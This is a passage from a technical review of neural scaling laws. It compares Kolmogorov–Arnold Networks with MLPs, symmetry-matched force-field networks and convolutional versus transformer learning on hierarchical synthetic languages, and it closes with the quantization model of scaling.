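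The MLP baseline followed a single power law over the whole range. Čadež and colleagues conclude that the three stages are characteristic of these KANs, but parts of the pattern could have other causes. Each network made 15 passes through its dataset, so networks with little data also had far fewer training steps. The slower stage may partly reflect a floor in the loss, since a network with four hidden nodes has limited accuracy and the fitted formula has no term for irreducible loss. If so, the exponent in that stage should rise with width. In BSRBF-KANs, it did on MNIST but hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST.

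The third task was to estimate three physical parameters from simulated images of a twisted magnetic material. After the initial plateau, the MSE of KANs followed a single power law with an exponent between 1.28 and 2.59, depending on the parameter and the variant. The exponents for MLPs ranged from 0.82 to 2.29 and increased with network size, whereas those for KANs hardly depended on size.

KANs therefore generally had higher exponents on this task, but the ranges overlap. The MLP values come from an earlier study by two of the three researchers. For the KANs, the team cropped the images from 100 by 100 pixels to 28 by 28, so the KANs and MLPs may not have been trained on the same inputs. High exponents are plausible here for any architecture. If the images vary only with the three physical parameters, their intrinsic dimension is 3, and Bahri and colleagues' 4/d rule gives an exponent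 of about 1.33.

These numbers also can't be compared directly with the predicted exponent of 4, which is for RMSE and parameters, not for MSE and data.

Čadež and colleagues also examined the functions that the networks had learned. In Gottlieb-KAN, almost all functions within a layer had the same shape, and training mainly changed their heights. This persisted even as the loss on the magnetic task fell by several orders of magnitude. If every function in a layer is a multiple of one function φ, the output of the layer becomes

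y_j = Σ_i a_ji·φ(x_i)

where the a_ji are ordinary weights. This is an MLP layer that applies its nonlinear function before the weights instead of after them. The network therefore made little use of the freedom to learn a different function on each connection. BSRBF-KAN did learn varied shapes on the image tasks, but Čadež and colleagues attribute its behaviour, and that of Faster-KAN, mainly to ReLU-based components and not to the splines.

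### KAN layers inside transformers

Liu and colleagues suggested replacing the MLPs in transformers with KANs but did not try it. *FlashKAT* (2025) lists three obstacles: KANs need more operations, B-splines run poorly on GPUs, and large KANs are unstable in training.

The Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer uses ratios of two polynomials instead of splines for its one-variable functions, and groups of connections share the same function. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) describes its results on the ImageNet photographs as strong for its number of parameters and operations. But this design is close to an MLP with learned activation functions. It also has no grid to refine, so it doesn't test the mechanism behind the exponent of 4.

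Alves and Vicente tested several kinds of KAN layer in language models. Their main comparison used transformers with about 13.8 million parameters, trained on BabyLM, a collection of roughly 10 million words of mostly simple or spoken language. They trained 61 models, with ten repetitions for each of the four most important designs.

The polynomial KAN and the layer from the Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer had slightly lower losses than a plain MLP. So did SwiGLU, a version of the MLP that is standard in large language models, so the improvement was not specific to KANs. The lower losses also did not consistently lead to higher accuracy on language tests. All four designs had an average accuracy between 62.4 and 63.1 per cent when telling correct sentences from incorrect ones in 59,875 pairs. The layer from the Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer scored 0.7 points higher than the plain MLP on the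 main set of pairs, but the MLP scored highest on a supplementary set.

KANs did worse in the larger experiments. Alves and Vicente trained a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, with a tiny MLP in place of each spline. It had a higher loss than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters. They also corrected the implementation of the Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer's layer and stabilised its training, but at 286 million parameters it still performed worse than SwiGLU. These results show no sign that KANs would have an advantage at much larger scale, but they don't rule it out, because the models are small by current standards.

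No published study appears to have fitted a scaling exponent for language models with KAN layers. Alves and Vicente used a different text corpus at each size, so an exponent can't be estimated by comparing their losses across sizes.

One experiment varied the grid size in a spline-based language model with about 10 million parameters, trained on 57,000 short dialogues. The loss was about the same with 2, 5 and 10 intervals, even though going from 2 to 10 should reduce the KAN approximation theorem's bound on the spline error by a factor of 625. Spline resolution therefore probably did not limit this model. Its number of nodes, its training data or the unpredictability of the text may have done so instead.

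## Whether the faster rate comes from the network or the target function

Yu and colleagues found that MLPs with spline activation functions matched KANs on the formulas where KANs had previously done better. The exponent of 4 may therefore come more from splines and simple formulas than from the KAN architecture. KANs could still have an advantage in what they can represent, how many parameters they need to represent it, or how easily training finds a good solution, and the evidence differs for each.

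### Rewriting a spline with powers of the ReLU

A spline is a sum of fixed bumps, and a few ReLUs can produce such a bump exactly. The simplest one rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls back to zero at 2:

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

The first term starts a slope of 1 at x = 0, the second turns it into −1 at x = 1, and the third flattens it at x = 2. Cubic splines need the cubic ReLU, σ(x) = max(0, x)³, and their bump has five terms:

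(σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1) + 6σ(x − 2) − 4σ(x − 3) + σ(x − 4)) / 6

This is a smooth curve with a height of 2/3 at x = 2. The five cubes cancel exactly beyond x = 4. *PowerMLP* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for any degree and any spacing of the grid points.

Neighbouring bumps share grid points, so a spline of degree k on G intervals takes G + 2k + 1 terms, or 17 for a cubic spline on ten intervals. Each term is one hidden unit of an MLP. A KAN layer with W inputs and W outputs has W² splines, so it becomes a hidden layer of (G + 2k + 1)·W² units. Wang and colleagues use this construction to prove that an MLP whose activation is the k-th power of the ReLU can exactly reproduce any KAN made only of splines. The proof excludes the SiLU base function that KANs usually add to each spline, because SiLU isn't made of polynomial pieces. Qiu and colleagues include it by adding the same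 base function to the layers of their MLP.

Conversely, a KAN can reproduce an MLP if the inputs stay within a bounded range. For each MLP layer, one KAN layer applies the weights using linear functions, and a second applies the power of the ReLU at each node. The KAN has the same width as the MLP, at most twice the depth, and two grid intervals. For an ordinary ReLU network of any size, the KAN needs at most about six times as many parameters.

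On bounded inputs, spline KANs and MLPs with the matching activation function represent the same functions, so MLPs can also use low-dimensional structure. Mhaskar and Poggio had shown years earlier that the exponents for MLPs can depend on arity instead of input dimension.

### The cost in parameters

The rewritten MLP can be much larger than the KAN. In a cubic KAN with ten nodes per layer and ten intervals, the connections between two layers have 1,300 parameters. The MLP has 1,700 units in each hidden layer, so about 2.9 million weights connect one hidden layer to the next. The KAN's parameter count grows in proportion to the number of intervals, G, and the MLP's in proportion to G². An error that falls as G^(−4) therefore falls as N^(−4) in the KAN but only as N^(−2) in the MLP, where N is the network's number of parameters. If no better rewriting existed, KANs would have twice the scaling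 exponent of MLPs.

Wang and colleagues take the difference as a sign that KANs with fine grids may represent some functions more efficiently. They show that the MLP can't be narrower if each KAN layer must become a single hidden layer and every connection has its own grid points. They leave open whether a deeper MLP could do better.

It can, at least in its number of parameters. The 1,700 units in a hidden layer only serve to compute ten sums, which the next hidden layer uses. A narrow layer in between can pass the sums on, because for every x ≥ 1

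σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1) = 6x

So three cubic ReLUs per sum are enough, provided a constant is added to keep the sum above 1. With 30 units in each narrow layer, each KAN layer takes about 102,000 weights instead of 2.9 million, and the number of weights grows in proportion to G. The MLP then also has an exponent of 4.

The MLP in this example still has a worse scaling constant, because it has nearly 80 times as many parameters as the KAN. At an exponent of 4, its RMSE would be about 40 million times as high as the KAN's if both had the same number of parameters. But most of the MLP's weights are zero, and Qiu and colleagues find that it needs no more nonzero parameters than the KAN. The gap also depends on measuring size in parameters, since KANs need many more operations for each one.

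Ni and colleagues rewrote KANs as MLPs for four of the five formulas in Liu and colleagues' original scaling test, in which the KANs' errors fell almost as fast as N^(−4) while the MLPs' levelled off. They left out the fifth, xy, because cubic splines represent it exactly. They fitted a spline to each of the known one-variable functions, using between 8 and 128 intervals, and assembled the splines into KANs without any training. Then they converted each KAN into an MLP with cubic ReLUs, which computes the same function and so has the same error.

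Further training did not improve on the converted MLP for the four-input and hundred-input formulas, but up to 200 small training steps lowered its error for the other two. The levelling off in the original test was therefore not caused by a limit on what MLPs in general can represent.

The MLPs in this test were much larger than the KANs, because Ni and colleagues used the direct rewriting and counted every weight, including the zeros. At 128 intervals, the formula with a hundred inputs takes about 3.2 million parameters in the MLP and about 13,200 in the KAN, by Wang and colleagues' count of units. The experiment also started from the known formulas, so it doesn't show that an MLP could learn them from examples.

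### Smooth functions in general

The formulas in the scaling test all have simple parts. Liu and colleagues accept that KANs can't escape the curse of dimensionality on all smooth functions, and Ni and colleagues quantify how many spline coefficients a KAN needs to handle a broad class of them. The class contains every function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose values and derivatives up to order n are at most 1 in size. The KAN must be able to approximate each of these functions to within ε everywhere, given suitable coefficients.

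The proof builds functions out of separate bumps. Dividing each axis into m intervals gives m^d small cubes, each of which either contains a smooth bump of height 3ε or doesn't. Narrow bumps have large derivatives unless they are also low, so m can grow only as fast as ε^(−1/n). There are 2^(m^d) ways to place the bumps, and the network must be able to approximate the function that each one gives.

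The network's output must be at least 2ε at the centre of a cube with a bump and at most ε at the centre of an empty cube. Checking whether the output is above 1.5ε at each centre therefore shows which cubes have bumps. Any selection of cubes can have bumps, so the architecture must be able to produce every yes-or-no labelling of the m^d centres. An architecture's VC dimension is the largest number of points for which it can do this. The VC dimension of an MLP with P parameters and a fixed power of the ReLU as its activation function is at most proportional to P². So P² must be at least proportional to m^d, and P must grow at least as fast as ε^(−d/2n).

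The rewriting then carries this result over to KANs. A KAN with P_KAN coefficients becomes an MLP with at most a constant times P_KAN² parameters, and so

P_KAN ≥ c·(ε₀/ε)^(d/4n)

Here c and ε₀ do not depend on d, so for any fixed ε below ε₀, the number of coefficients grows at least exponentially with the number of inputs. If n is 1 and ε is a tenth of ε₀, every four additional inputs multiply the bound by ten. The true growth could be faster, because Wang and colleagues' best construction needs on the order of ε^(−d/2n) parameters.

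The lower bound doesn't contradict the exponent of 4, which holds for functions that a KAN of fixed shape can represent with smooth one-variable functions. The bound applies to the worst function in a far larger class and doesn't show that any function of practical interest is hard. It also covers only KANs made entirely of splines. Adding one fixed SiLU function to each connection seems unlikely to remove the exponential growth, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

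The accuracy threshold ε₀ also limits the result. With the constants in the proof, ε₀ can be close to 1/12 when n is 1 but is below 10^(−12) when n is 4, because a smooth bump that fits into a small cube has a very large fourth derivative. At the smoothness that cubic splines require, n = 4, the theorem therefore guarantees exponential growth in d only for errors so small that trained networks rarely reach them. A more careful proof might raise the threshold.

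### Why the two networks train differently

Two networks that represent the same functions can still learn differently, because gradient descent changes parameters and each network uses different parameters for the same function. In a KAN, each spline coefficient affects only a short stretch of the curve. In the rewritten MLP, each cubic ReLU is nonzero everywhere to the right of its grid point, so changing its weight to correct the curve in one place also changes the curve farther right, and other weights have to compensate.

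*Leveraging KANs for Expedient Training of Multichannel MLPs* (Actor, Harper and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gradient step on the spline coefficients is equivalent to a step on the ReLU weights with the gradient first multiplied by a fixed matrix. Numerical analysts call this preconditioning. An MLP with the same structure would follow the same training path if its optimizer applied that matrix, so the benefit comes from the choice of coordinates and not from the set of functions the network can represent.

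The choice of coordinates affects spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. When the loss is quadratic in the parameters, gradient descent shrinks each component of the error at its own rate. The condition number is the ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest. When it is large, some components take far longer to learn than others, and in ReLU networks the components learned last tend to be the rapidly varying ones.

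Wang and colleagues compare condition numbers for simple MLPs and KANs. For an MLP with one hidden layer of n units, they cite a known result that the condition number grows as n⁴ with ordinary ReLUs and as n⁸ with cubic ones. For a KAN with a single layer, they prove that it is at most proportional to the number of inputs, whatever the grid size. This result excludes a few directions in which the coefficients can change without changing the output, such as adding a constant to one spline and subtracting it from another. But a single-layer KAN can only add up functions of single inputs, and Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as highly simplified.

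Their experiments support the same conclusion. In one, networks fitted a sum of ten sine waves with 5 to 50 cycles each. KANs that were deep enough and had fine enough grids learned almost all the waves at the same time, within 8,000 steps. ReLU MLPs still fitted the fastest waves poorly after 80,000 steps. In another, networks solved a Poisson equation whose solution contained a fast wave. The error of a KAN with ten hidden nodes barely rose as the wave's frequency increased, while a much larger MLP performed poorly at the two highest frequencies.

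When Wang and colleagues fitted random functions with two to four inputs, MLPs had lower training loss on the smoother functions and KANs on the rougher ones. MLPs with powers of the ReLU, which can represent a KAN exactly, did even worse than standard MLPs. KANs also overfitted more on the complicated functions, although using ten times as much data reduced this. Spectral bias can be useful when data are noisy, because it makes a network slow to fit the noise.

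Correlated inputs may weaken the advantage. Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the inputs vary independently and evenly over a cube, but successive values in a time series usually resemble each other. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that this correlation brings spectral bias back.

Spectral bias could explain some of the gap in the original scaling test. One of the test's formulas, J0(20x), oscillates rapidly, and if a network learns fine detail slowly, its error will level off when training stops after a fixed number of steps. Spectral bias is less convincing as an explanation for the gap on the formula with a hundred inputs, because that formula's one-variable functions are all smooth and vary slowly.

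### Components that mix several inputs

A KAN applies its functions to one number at a time, so it should do best on targets built the same way. Ni and colleagues tested this with ridge functions, which apply a one-variable function φ to a weighted sum of inputs. Each target was a sum of 4, 16 or 64 ridge functions in 4, 16 or 64 dimensions. The important variable was s, the number of inputs in each weighted sum. Each ridge function depends on a single input at s = 1 and mixes inputs at larger s.

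They used the square, sine, tanh and SiLU functions for φ. The KANs used only splines, and the MLPs could use ReLU, tanh, SiLU or sine units. For each parameter budget up to 100,000, they selected the best KAN and the best MLP from nearly 175,000 training runs.

KANs had a strong advantage at s = 1 for all four choices of φ. For squares in 16 dimensions, the advantage shrank sharply once each component used two or more inputs, and MLPs were generally better at the smallest budgets. But at the largest budget, KANs had lower error on all these square targets, even when each component mixed all 16 inputs.

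The MLPs lead at small parameter counts because they need fewer parameters to compute a weighted sum. An MLP needs one weight per input, while a KAN has to use an entire spline as a straight line, which takes seven parameters even on the coarsest grid in this experiment. For 16 ridge functions of 16 inputs, a KAN of the natural shape has about 1,900 parameters, compared with 289 for an MLP with one hidden layer. This difference matters less at large parameter counts, where the squares suit the KAN because a cubic spline can represent a parabola exactly and none of the four activation functions can.

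The choice of activation functions also affected the comparison on sine targets. When Ni and colleagues excluded MLPs with sine units, KANs had the lower error on 20 of 24 targets in 4 and 16 dimensions at a budget of 10,000 parameters. Mixing the inputs still reduced the KANs' lead. The ridge experiments compare errors at fixed budgets, so they don't show whether the KANs' advantage is in the exponent or the constant.

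Ni and colleagues also examined an MLP that could represent its target exactly. The target was a sum of 64 sine ridge functions in 64 dimensions, and the MLP had 64 sine units. With weights set by hand, the MLP had an MSE of about 2 × 10^(−13). After training from random weights on a target with s = 1, where each ridge function depends on a single input, its MSE was 0.54, compared with about 1 for always predicting the average. When the MLP started with the correct direction for each ridge function and had to learn only the rest, the MSE fell to about 9 × 10^(−6). Training from random weights had therefore failed to find the directions, even though this only required matching units to single inputs. Michaud and colleagues' MLPs had a similar problem with their sum of three products.

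Ordinary MLPs may develop some of the structure that KANs build in. In *Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks*, Vanherreweghe, Freedman and Adams (2025) trained MLPs on MNIST handwritten digits and measured how each hidden unit responds to small changes in each pixel. In the ideal Kolmogorov–Arnold pattern, this response is concentrated on very few combinations of units and inputs. The trained networks were closer to this pattern than randomly initialised ones. Larger networks showed the pattern more strongly but were no more accurate than small ones, so there is no evidence that the pattern improves learning or scaling.

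### True and random labels

In a final experiment, Ni and colleagues removed the structure from the target. They trained KANs and ReLU MLPs on 60,000 MNIST images, once with the true labels and once with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. The table gives accuracy on new images for the true labels and accuracy on the training images for the random ones. Guessing gives about 10 per cent.

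| Labels | Network | Up to 5,000 parameters | Up to 20,000 | Up to 100,000 | Up to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | MLP | 87.5% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| True | KAN | 54.8% | 89.6% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Random | MLP | 11.7% | 18.2% | 47.6% | 100.0% |
| Random | KAN | 12.3% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 19.4% |

The last column exaggerates the difference because the KANs had at most 32 nodes per layer, which limited the largest to about 195,000 parameters, while the MLPs could use up to twice as many. The sizes are closer at a budget of 100,000 parameters, where the MLPs still fitted nearly three times as many random labels.

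Part of the reason is again that each connection in a KAN needs more parameters than one in an MLP. With 784 pixels as input, each node in a KAN's first hidden layer takes 4,704 parameters, compared with 785 for an MLP unit. Under a limit of 100,000 parameters, the KANs could have only 16 nodes per layer, while the MLPs could have 64. Most MNIST pixels are also close to black or white, so using a curve instead of a single weight adds little.

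These results seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that KANs overfit easily. But the KANs in Wang's overfitting tests had up to 50 intervals and at most four inputs, whereas the KANs here had three intervals and 784 inputs. The KANs here also lacked the SiLU base function, which Liu and colleagues had found helpful early in training, so standard KANs might memorise more.

The training advantage therefore holds only under certain conditions. It is clearest for functions with few inputs and fine detail, and for functions whose components each depend on a single input. In other cases, learned one-variable functions can be an inefficient substitute for weights. None of these experiments measured a scaling exponent for trained networks, so the evidence that KANs learn at a faster rate still comes mainly from Liu and colleagues' original scaling curves, which used formulas chosen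 to have a smooth KAN form.

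## Architectures matched to symmetry or hierarchy in the data

KANs are designed for targets whose components each depend on a single input, and they do best on those targets. Other architectures are designed for data with symmetry or hierarchy, and researchers have compared how fast they scale with how fast networks without that built-in structure scale.

### Symmetry in molecules

The energy of a water molecule depends on the distances and angles between its atoms, not on which way the molecule points. If someone rotates the molecule, its energy stays the same and the force on each atom rotates with it. A function with this property is equivariant, which means that

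f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every rotation g. An equivariant network satisfies this equation whatever its weights are. An unconstrained network has to learn from examples that the forces on an upright molecule also determine the forces on a tilted one.

Neural force fields are networks that predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms. They replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations in simulations of molecules. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, compared four of them. In all four, each atom repeatedly receives messages from nearby atoms, but the messages use geometry differently:

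- The unconstrained network takes the relative position of two atoms as plain coordinates.
- EGNN stores vectors that rotate with the molecule but computes its messages from their lengths.
- GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms.
- eSEN uses spherical tensors, which describe how a quantity varies with direction in more detail than a vector can.

EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built into their architectures. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained each network for one pass over up to 34 million molecules, which contain about 920 million atoms. They kept each architecture's depth fixed and increased its width until the network filled one GPU's memory.

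| Network | Largest size (parameters) | Exponent in parameters | Exponent in data | Exponent in compute | Growth in compute to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 79 million | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | 63 million | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 8.3 million | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | 3.7 million | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

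The loss sums energy and force errors without squaring them, so these exponents are comparable to RMSE exponents. The irreducible loss is close to zero in all four fits.

According to the fitted laws, eSEN's compute advantage over the unconstrained network grows quickly with budget. The largest unconstrained network used about 4 × 10^17 operations, and eSEN reaches the same loss with about a hundredth of that. When the unconstrained network's budget is 100 times smaller, eSEN needs about a fifth of it to match the loss. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ranking of slopes when they measured training in GPU-hours, which is a harder test for equivariant networks because they use GPUs less efficiently.

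However, the evidence for eSEN covers a narrow range of model sizes. Its largest version had only about eight times as many parameters as its smallest, compared with over 350 times for the unconstrained network.

### How much of the gain comes from symmetry

Rotations have only three degrees of freedom, while a molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh suspect that symmetry does more than reduce the dimension of the data. A rough calculation with Sharma and Kaplan's theory supports this. For a piecewise linear approximation and an unsquared error, the parameter exponent is 2/d, where d is the dimension of the data. An exponent of 0.28 therefore implies a dimension of about 7, and removing three dimensions would raise the exponent to 0.48. This is close to the exponent for GemNet-OC but well below the 0.82 for eSEN.

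The differences among the three symmetric networks also show that symmetry isn't the only cause. EGNN adds rotational symmetry to the unconstrained network and raises the compute exponent by about a fifth. Moving from EGNN to eSEN, which is just as symmetric, more than doubles the exponent, and adding finer directional detail within eSEN raises it again. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from how much geometric information a symmetric network can process in each layer. The designs also differ in other ways, such as depth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any single feature.

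Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to give the unconstrained network the symmetry without changing its architecture:

- **Data augmentation.** They trained on 1 per cent of the molecules for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the network eventually overfitted and left its power law. Randomly rotating the molecules restored the compute exponent of about 0.14, but eSEN's lead kept growing.
- **A symmetry penalty.** They added the errors on five rotated copies of each molecule to the loss. The data exponent rose slightly and the parameter exponent fell, while the compute exponent stayed the same. Each example also took six times as much compute.
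- **Averaging at test time.** They averaged the predictions for many rotated copies after turning them back. This slightly improved the constant, left the parameter exponent unchanged and stopped helping much beyond about 32 rotations.

### A case where symmetry changes only the constant

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared networks that were more alike. They trained a standard transformer and an equivariant transformer to predict the motion of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. Both networks used the same attention pattern and the same rule for keeping objects rigid, and training took between 10^16 and 10^19 operations.

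The compute exponent was 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping confidence intervals. At every budget, the equivariant transformer had about half the loss of the standard one. Symmetry therefore improved the scaling constant, but there was no sign that it improved the exponent. These exponents are for MSE and would be half as large for RMSE.

The constant still matters. By the fitted laws, at 10^18 operations, the standard transformer needs about 12 times as much compute to match the equivariant one. But these are theoretical operation counts, and Brehmer and colleagues found that models with equal counts could differ tenfold in training time. With their implementation, slower execution of the equivariant model could cancel most of its advantage.

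Their separate exponents for parameters and data show that one exponent isn't enough to judge an architecture. The equivariant transformer's data exponent was much higher (0.73 against 0.38), but its parameter exponent was much lower (0.35 against 0.91), and these differences roughly cancelled in the compute exponent.

Brehmer and colleagues also fixed the compute at 10^18 operations and varied the number of distinct training tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. The equivariant transformer's lead was largest when data were scarce. Data augmentation closed this gap when the standard transformer made thousands of passes over its data. In a single pass, augmentation made no difference because no example was repeated. Augmentation can therefore make up for a shortage of data, but it did not remove the equivariant transformer's advantage in compute.

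Newer work on force fields is also divided. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) reports that built-in geometric features helped small models with little data, and its results support the view that larger models can learn such features themselves. But in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), larger models did worse than smaller ones when they had to learn symmetry from data augmentation alone. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) treats the choice between built-in physics and greater scale as unresolved.

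### A language with layered rules

Hierarchy allows a cleaner test, because researchers can write the rules themselves. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, generated sequences of tokens as follows:

- Start with one hidden symbol.
- Pick one of its m rules at random and replace the symbol with the pair that the rule prescribes.
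- Do the same with every symbol in the result, using the rules for the next level.

After four levels, the sequence has 16 tokens. Each level has its own alphabet of v symbols, and its rules are the same at every position. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so the symbol behind a pair can always be determined. The network takes every token except the last as input and predicts the last one.

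Suppose a hidden symbol can become either "bc" or "de". The two pairs are then interchangeable, so the last token has the same probabilities after either of them. A network that learns this can treat both pairs as one symbol, which shortens the sequence and leaves one less level to learn. But it can learn this only from enough examples to measure the correlation between the pair and the last token. Each extra link on the path between them in the tree weakens that correlation and multiplies the number of examples needed by m.

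For a transformer, reaching one level further up the tree adds two links to the path, one up and one down, so each level takes m² times as many examples as the one before. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so once it has learned to group the pairs closest to the last token, where the correlation is strongest, it can group all the other pairs the same way. It can then look for correlations with the hidden symbols instead of the tokens. Each further level therefore adds only one link and takes m times as many examples.

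Each level that the network works out multiplies its reducible loss by f = m/v, the share of all possible pairs that the rules actually use. After ℓ levels, the reducible loss is proportional to f^ℓ. The number of examples D is proportional to m^(2ℓ) for the transformer and m^ℓ for the convolutional network. Solving for ℓ gives the data exponents

transformer: log(1/f) / (2·log m)

convolutional network: log(1/f) / log m

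The convolutional network's exponent is thus always twice the transformer's. With 16 symbols and four rules per symbol, f is 1/4, and the exponent is 0.5 for the transformer and 1 for the convolutional network. Cutting reducible loss tenfold then takes 100 times as many examples for the transformer and 10 times as many for the convolutional network. With 24 symbols and six rules per symbol, the exponents are 0.39 and 0.77, respectively.

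### The measured learning curves

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks with four layers on a constant supply of new sequences, so the number of training steps measured the amount of data. The loss fell in stages as the networks learned one level after another. For several values of m and v, the overall slopes agreed with the predictions. They checked this by drawing lines with the predicted slopes over the curves, and there are no separately fitted exponents. Four levels also give only a few stages for judging a slope.

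The two architectures used different optimizers, but this didn't cause the difference in slope. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained the transformer with the convolutional network's optimizer, its curve shifted without becoming steeper.

They then tested a network with the same local connections but separate weights at every position. It matched the convolutional network for the first two steps. After that, its curve had the same shape as the transformer's, apart from a constant factor in the number of training steps. The better exponent therefore came mainly from shared weights, while local connections seem to have improved only the constant. Poggio and colleagues found the opposite on photographs, but they compared accuracy at one size, not slopes.

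Cagnetta and colleagues also changed hidden symbols in the tree and measured how the networks' internal activations responded. As training progressed, the activations in both architectures became sensitive to symbols at higher and higher levels, but stayed almost the same when only the choice of rule below a symbol changed. The transformer therefore learned the same hierarchy as the convolutional network, but needed more data.

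### When built-in structure changes the exponent

In both cases, a matched network saves data or parameters because it doesn't have to learn the structure. This saving doesn't always change the exponent. If a network has to learn a fact only once, such as how forces rotate, building that fact into the architecture saves a fixed amount or a fixed proportion of the resources. The exponent improves only if the proportional saving keeps growing as the loss falls. This happens with the synthetic language, where the convolutional network saves another factor of m at each level. For force fields, nobody has yet derived the exponents, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh call for a theory that would.

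The designers also knew the structure in advance. By the laws of physics, forces rotate with the molecule, and Cagnetta and colleagues wrote the rules of their language. They gave the convolutional network one layer for each level, with filters that covered exactly one pair at a time, but their transformer had only attention steps, without MLPs.

Phrases in natural language, however, vary in length. The subject of "dogs bark" is one word, while the subject of "the old dogs bark" is three, so a filter that always groups words in pairs would split the second subject. The meaning of a phrase can also depend on words far outside it. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest adding trees of varying shape and context-dependent rules to their synthetic languages, since attention might handle these better than fixed filters.

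### A proposed test of what the network learned

A steeper scaling curve alone doesn't prove that an architecture scales faster because it matches the data. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, September 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes measuring the network's representations separately and using those measurements to predict the curve.

The simplest version of the theory divides the target into independent parts, each of which removes a fixed amount of squared error once the network has learned it. The loss can't fall below the error from parts that the architecture can't represent, so a network built for the wrong structure could level off early. The other parts determine the exponent. If the j-th most important of these accounts for an error proportional to j^(−b), with b above 1, then learning the first J leaves an error from the rest proportional to J^(−(b−1)).

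Let N be the number of parts that the network has learned in total, including any that don't help with the task. If J grows as N^ρ, the exponent is

ρ(b − 1)

A network that always wastes half its capacity still has ρ = 1, so the waste affects only the constant. The exponent gets worse if the wasted share grows with scale.

Networks may also skip an important part and learn less important ones first. J then counts only the parts before the first gap, and the exponent can be higher than ρ(b − 1), up to the smaller of b − 1 and ρb. For b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25, it can range from 0.15 to 0.40. J alone is therefore not always enough to predict the exponent.

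Wang proposes testing this in two stages. The first uses a small system in which researchers know all the parts and can observe which ones the network has learned. In the second, researchers would train at least two combinations of architecture and training method on two kinds of task, chosen so that each combination should have the advantage on one of them. They would measure the representations at small budgets, before fitting any loss curves, and predict which combination has the better exponent on each task. If the measured advantage switches between tasks but the ranking of the exponents doesn't, the theory has failed on those tasks. The predictions also have to beat a simpler model in which all combinations share one exponent and differ only in how efficiently they use resources.

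Neither stage has results yet. Wang reanalysed public training records of four language models but concludes that the records can't show whether the proposed mechanism is at work. For language, nobody has a list of the parts or their importance, so researchers would have to use indirect measures, such as the effective number of dimensions in a network's activations. They would first have to show that such a measure predicts losses better than the resources alone do.

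## Other explanations of the exponents of language models

A better function approximator would raise the exponents of language models only if they are low because functions are hard to approximate. Several theories instead attribute the exponents to statistical regularities in text, such as how quickly frequency falls from the most common pieces of knowledge to the rarest. Others attribute them to features that nearly all language models share, such as the softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities.

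### Skills learned in order of frequency

Wang's proposed test requires a list of the parts of a task and their importance. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already suggested what such a list might look like for language. They assume that predicting text depends on many separate "quanta", which are facts or skills such as continuing a numbered list. In their model, a network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. The k-th most common quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

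If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps, the reducible loss after n quanta is proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

Σ_{k>n} k^(−(α+1)) ≈ n^(−α)/α

If α = 1, the frequencies are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to 1.645. The first ten quanta account for 1.550, leaving 0.095. The first hundred leave 0.00995, so learning ten times as many quanta cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. With α = 0.083, a value that Michaud and colleagues measured for language models, ten times as many quanta lower the reducible loss by only 17 per cent.

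If each quantum takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the parameter exponent is α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a quantum only if the quantum comes up a minimum number of times in the training set. The n-th quantum comes up about D·n^(−(α+1)) times in D examples, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the data exponent is α/(1+α). Havrilla and Liao's theorems imply the same relation between the two exponents, and the corrected Chinchilla fit also conflicts with it here. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to show whether the relation holds.

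Their cleanest evidence comes from an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. Each subtask asks whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 is odd or even. Small ReLU networks learned most subtasks abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The mechanism therefore works when the data have the right structure, but not all the exponents matched the predictions. For α = 0.4, the predicted exponent in training steps was 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45, because rare subtasks took less extra training than their frequencies suggested.

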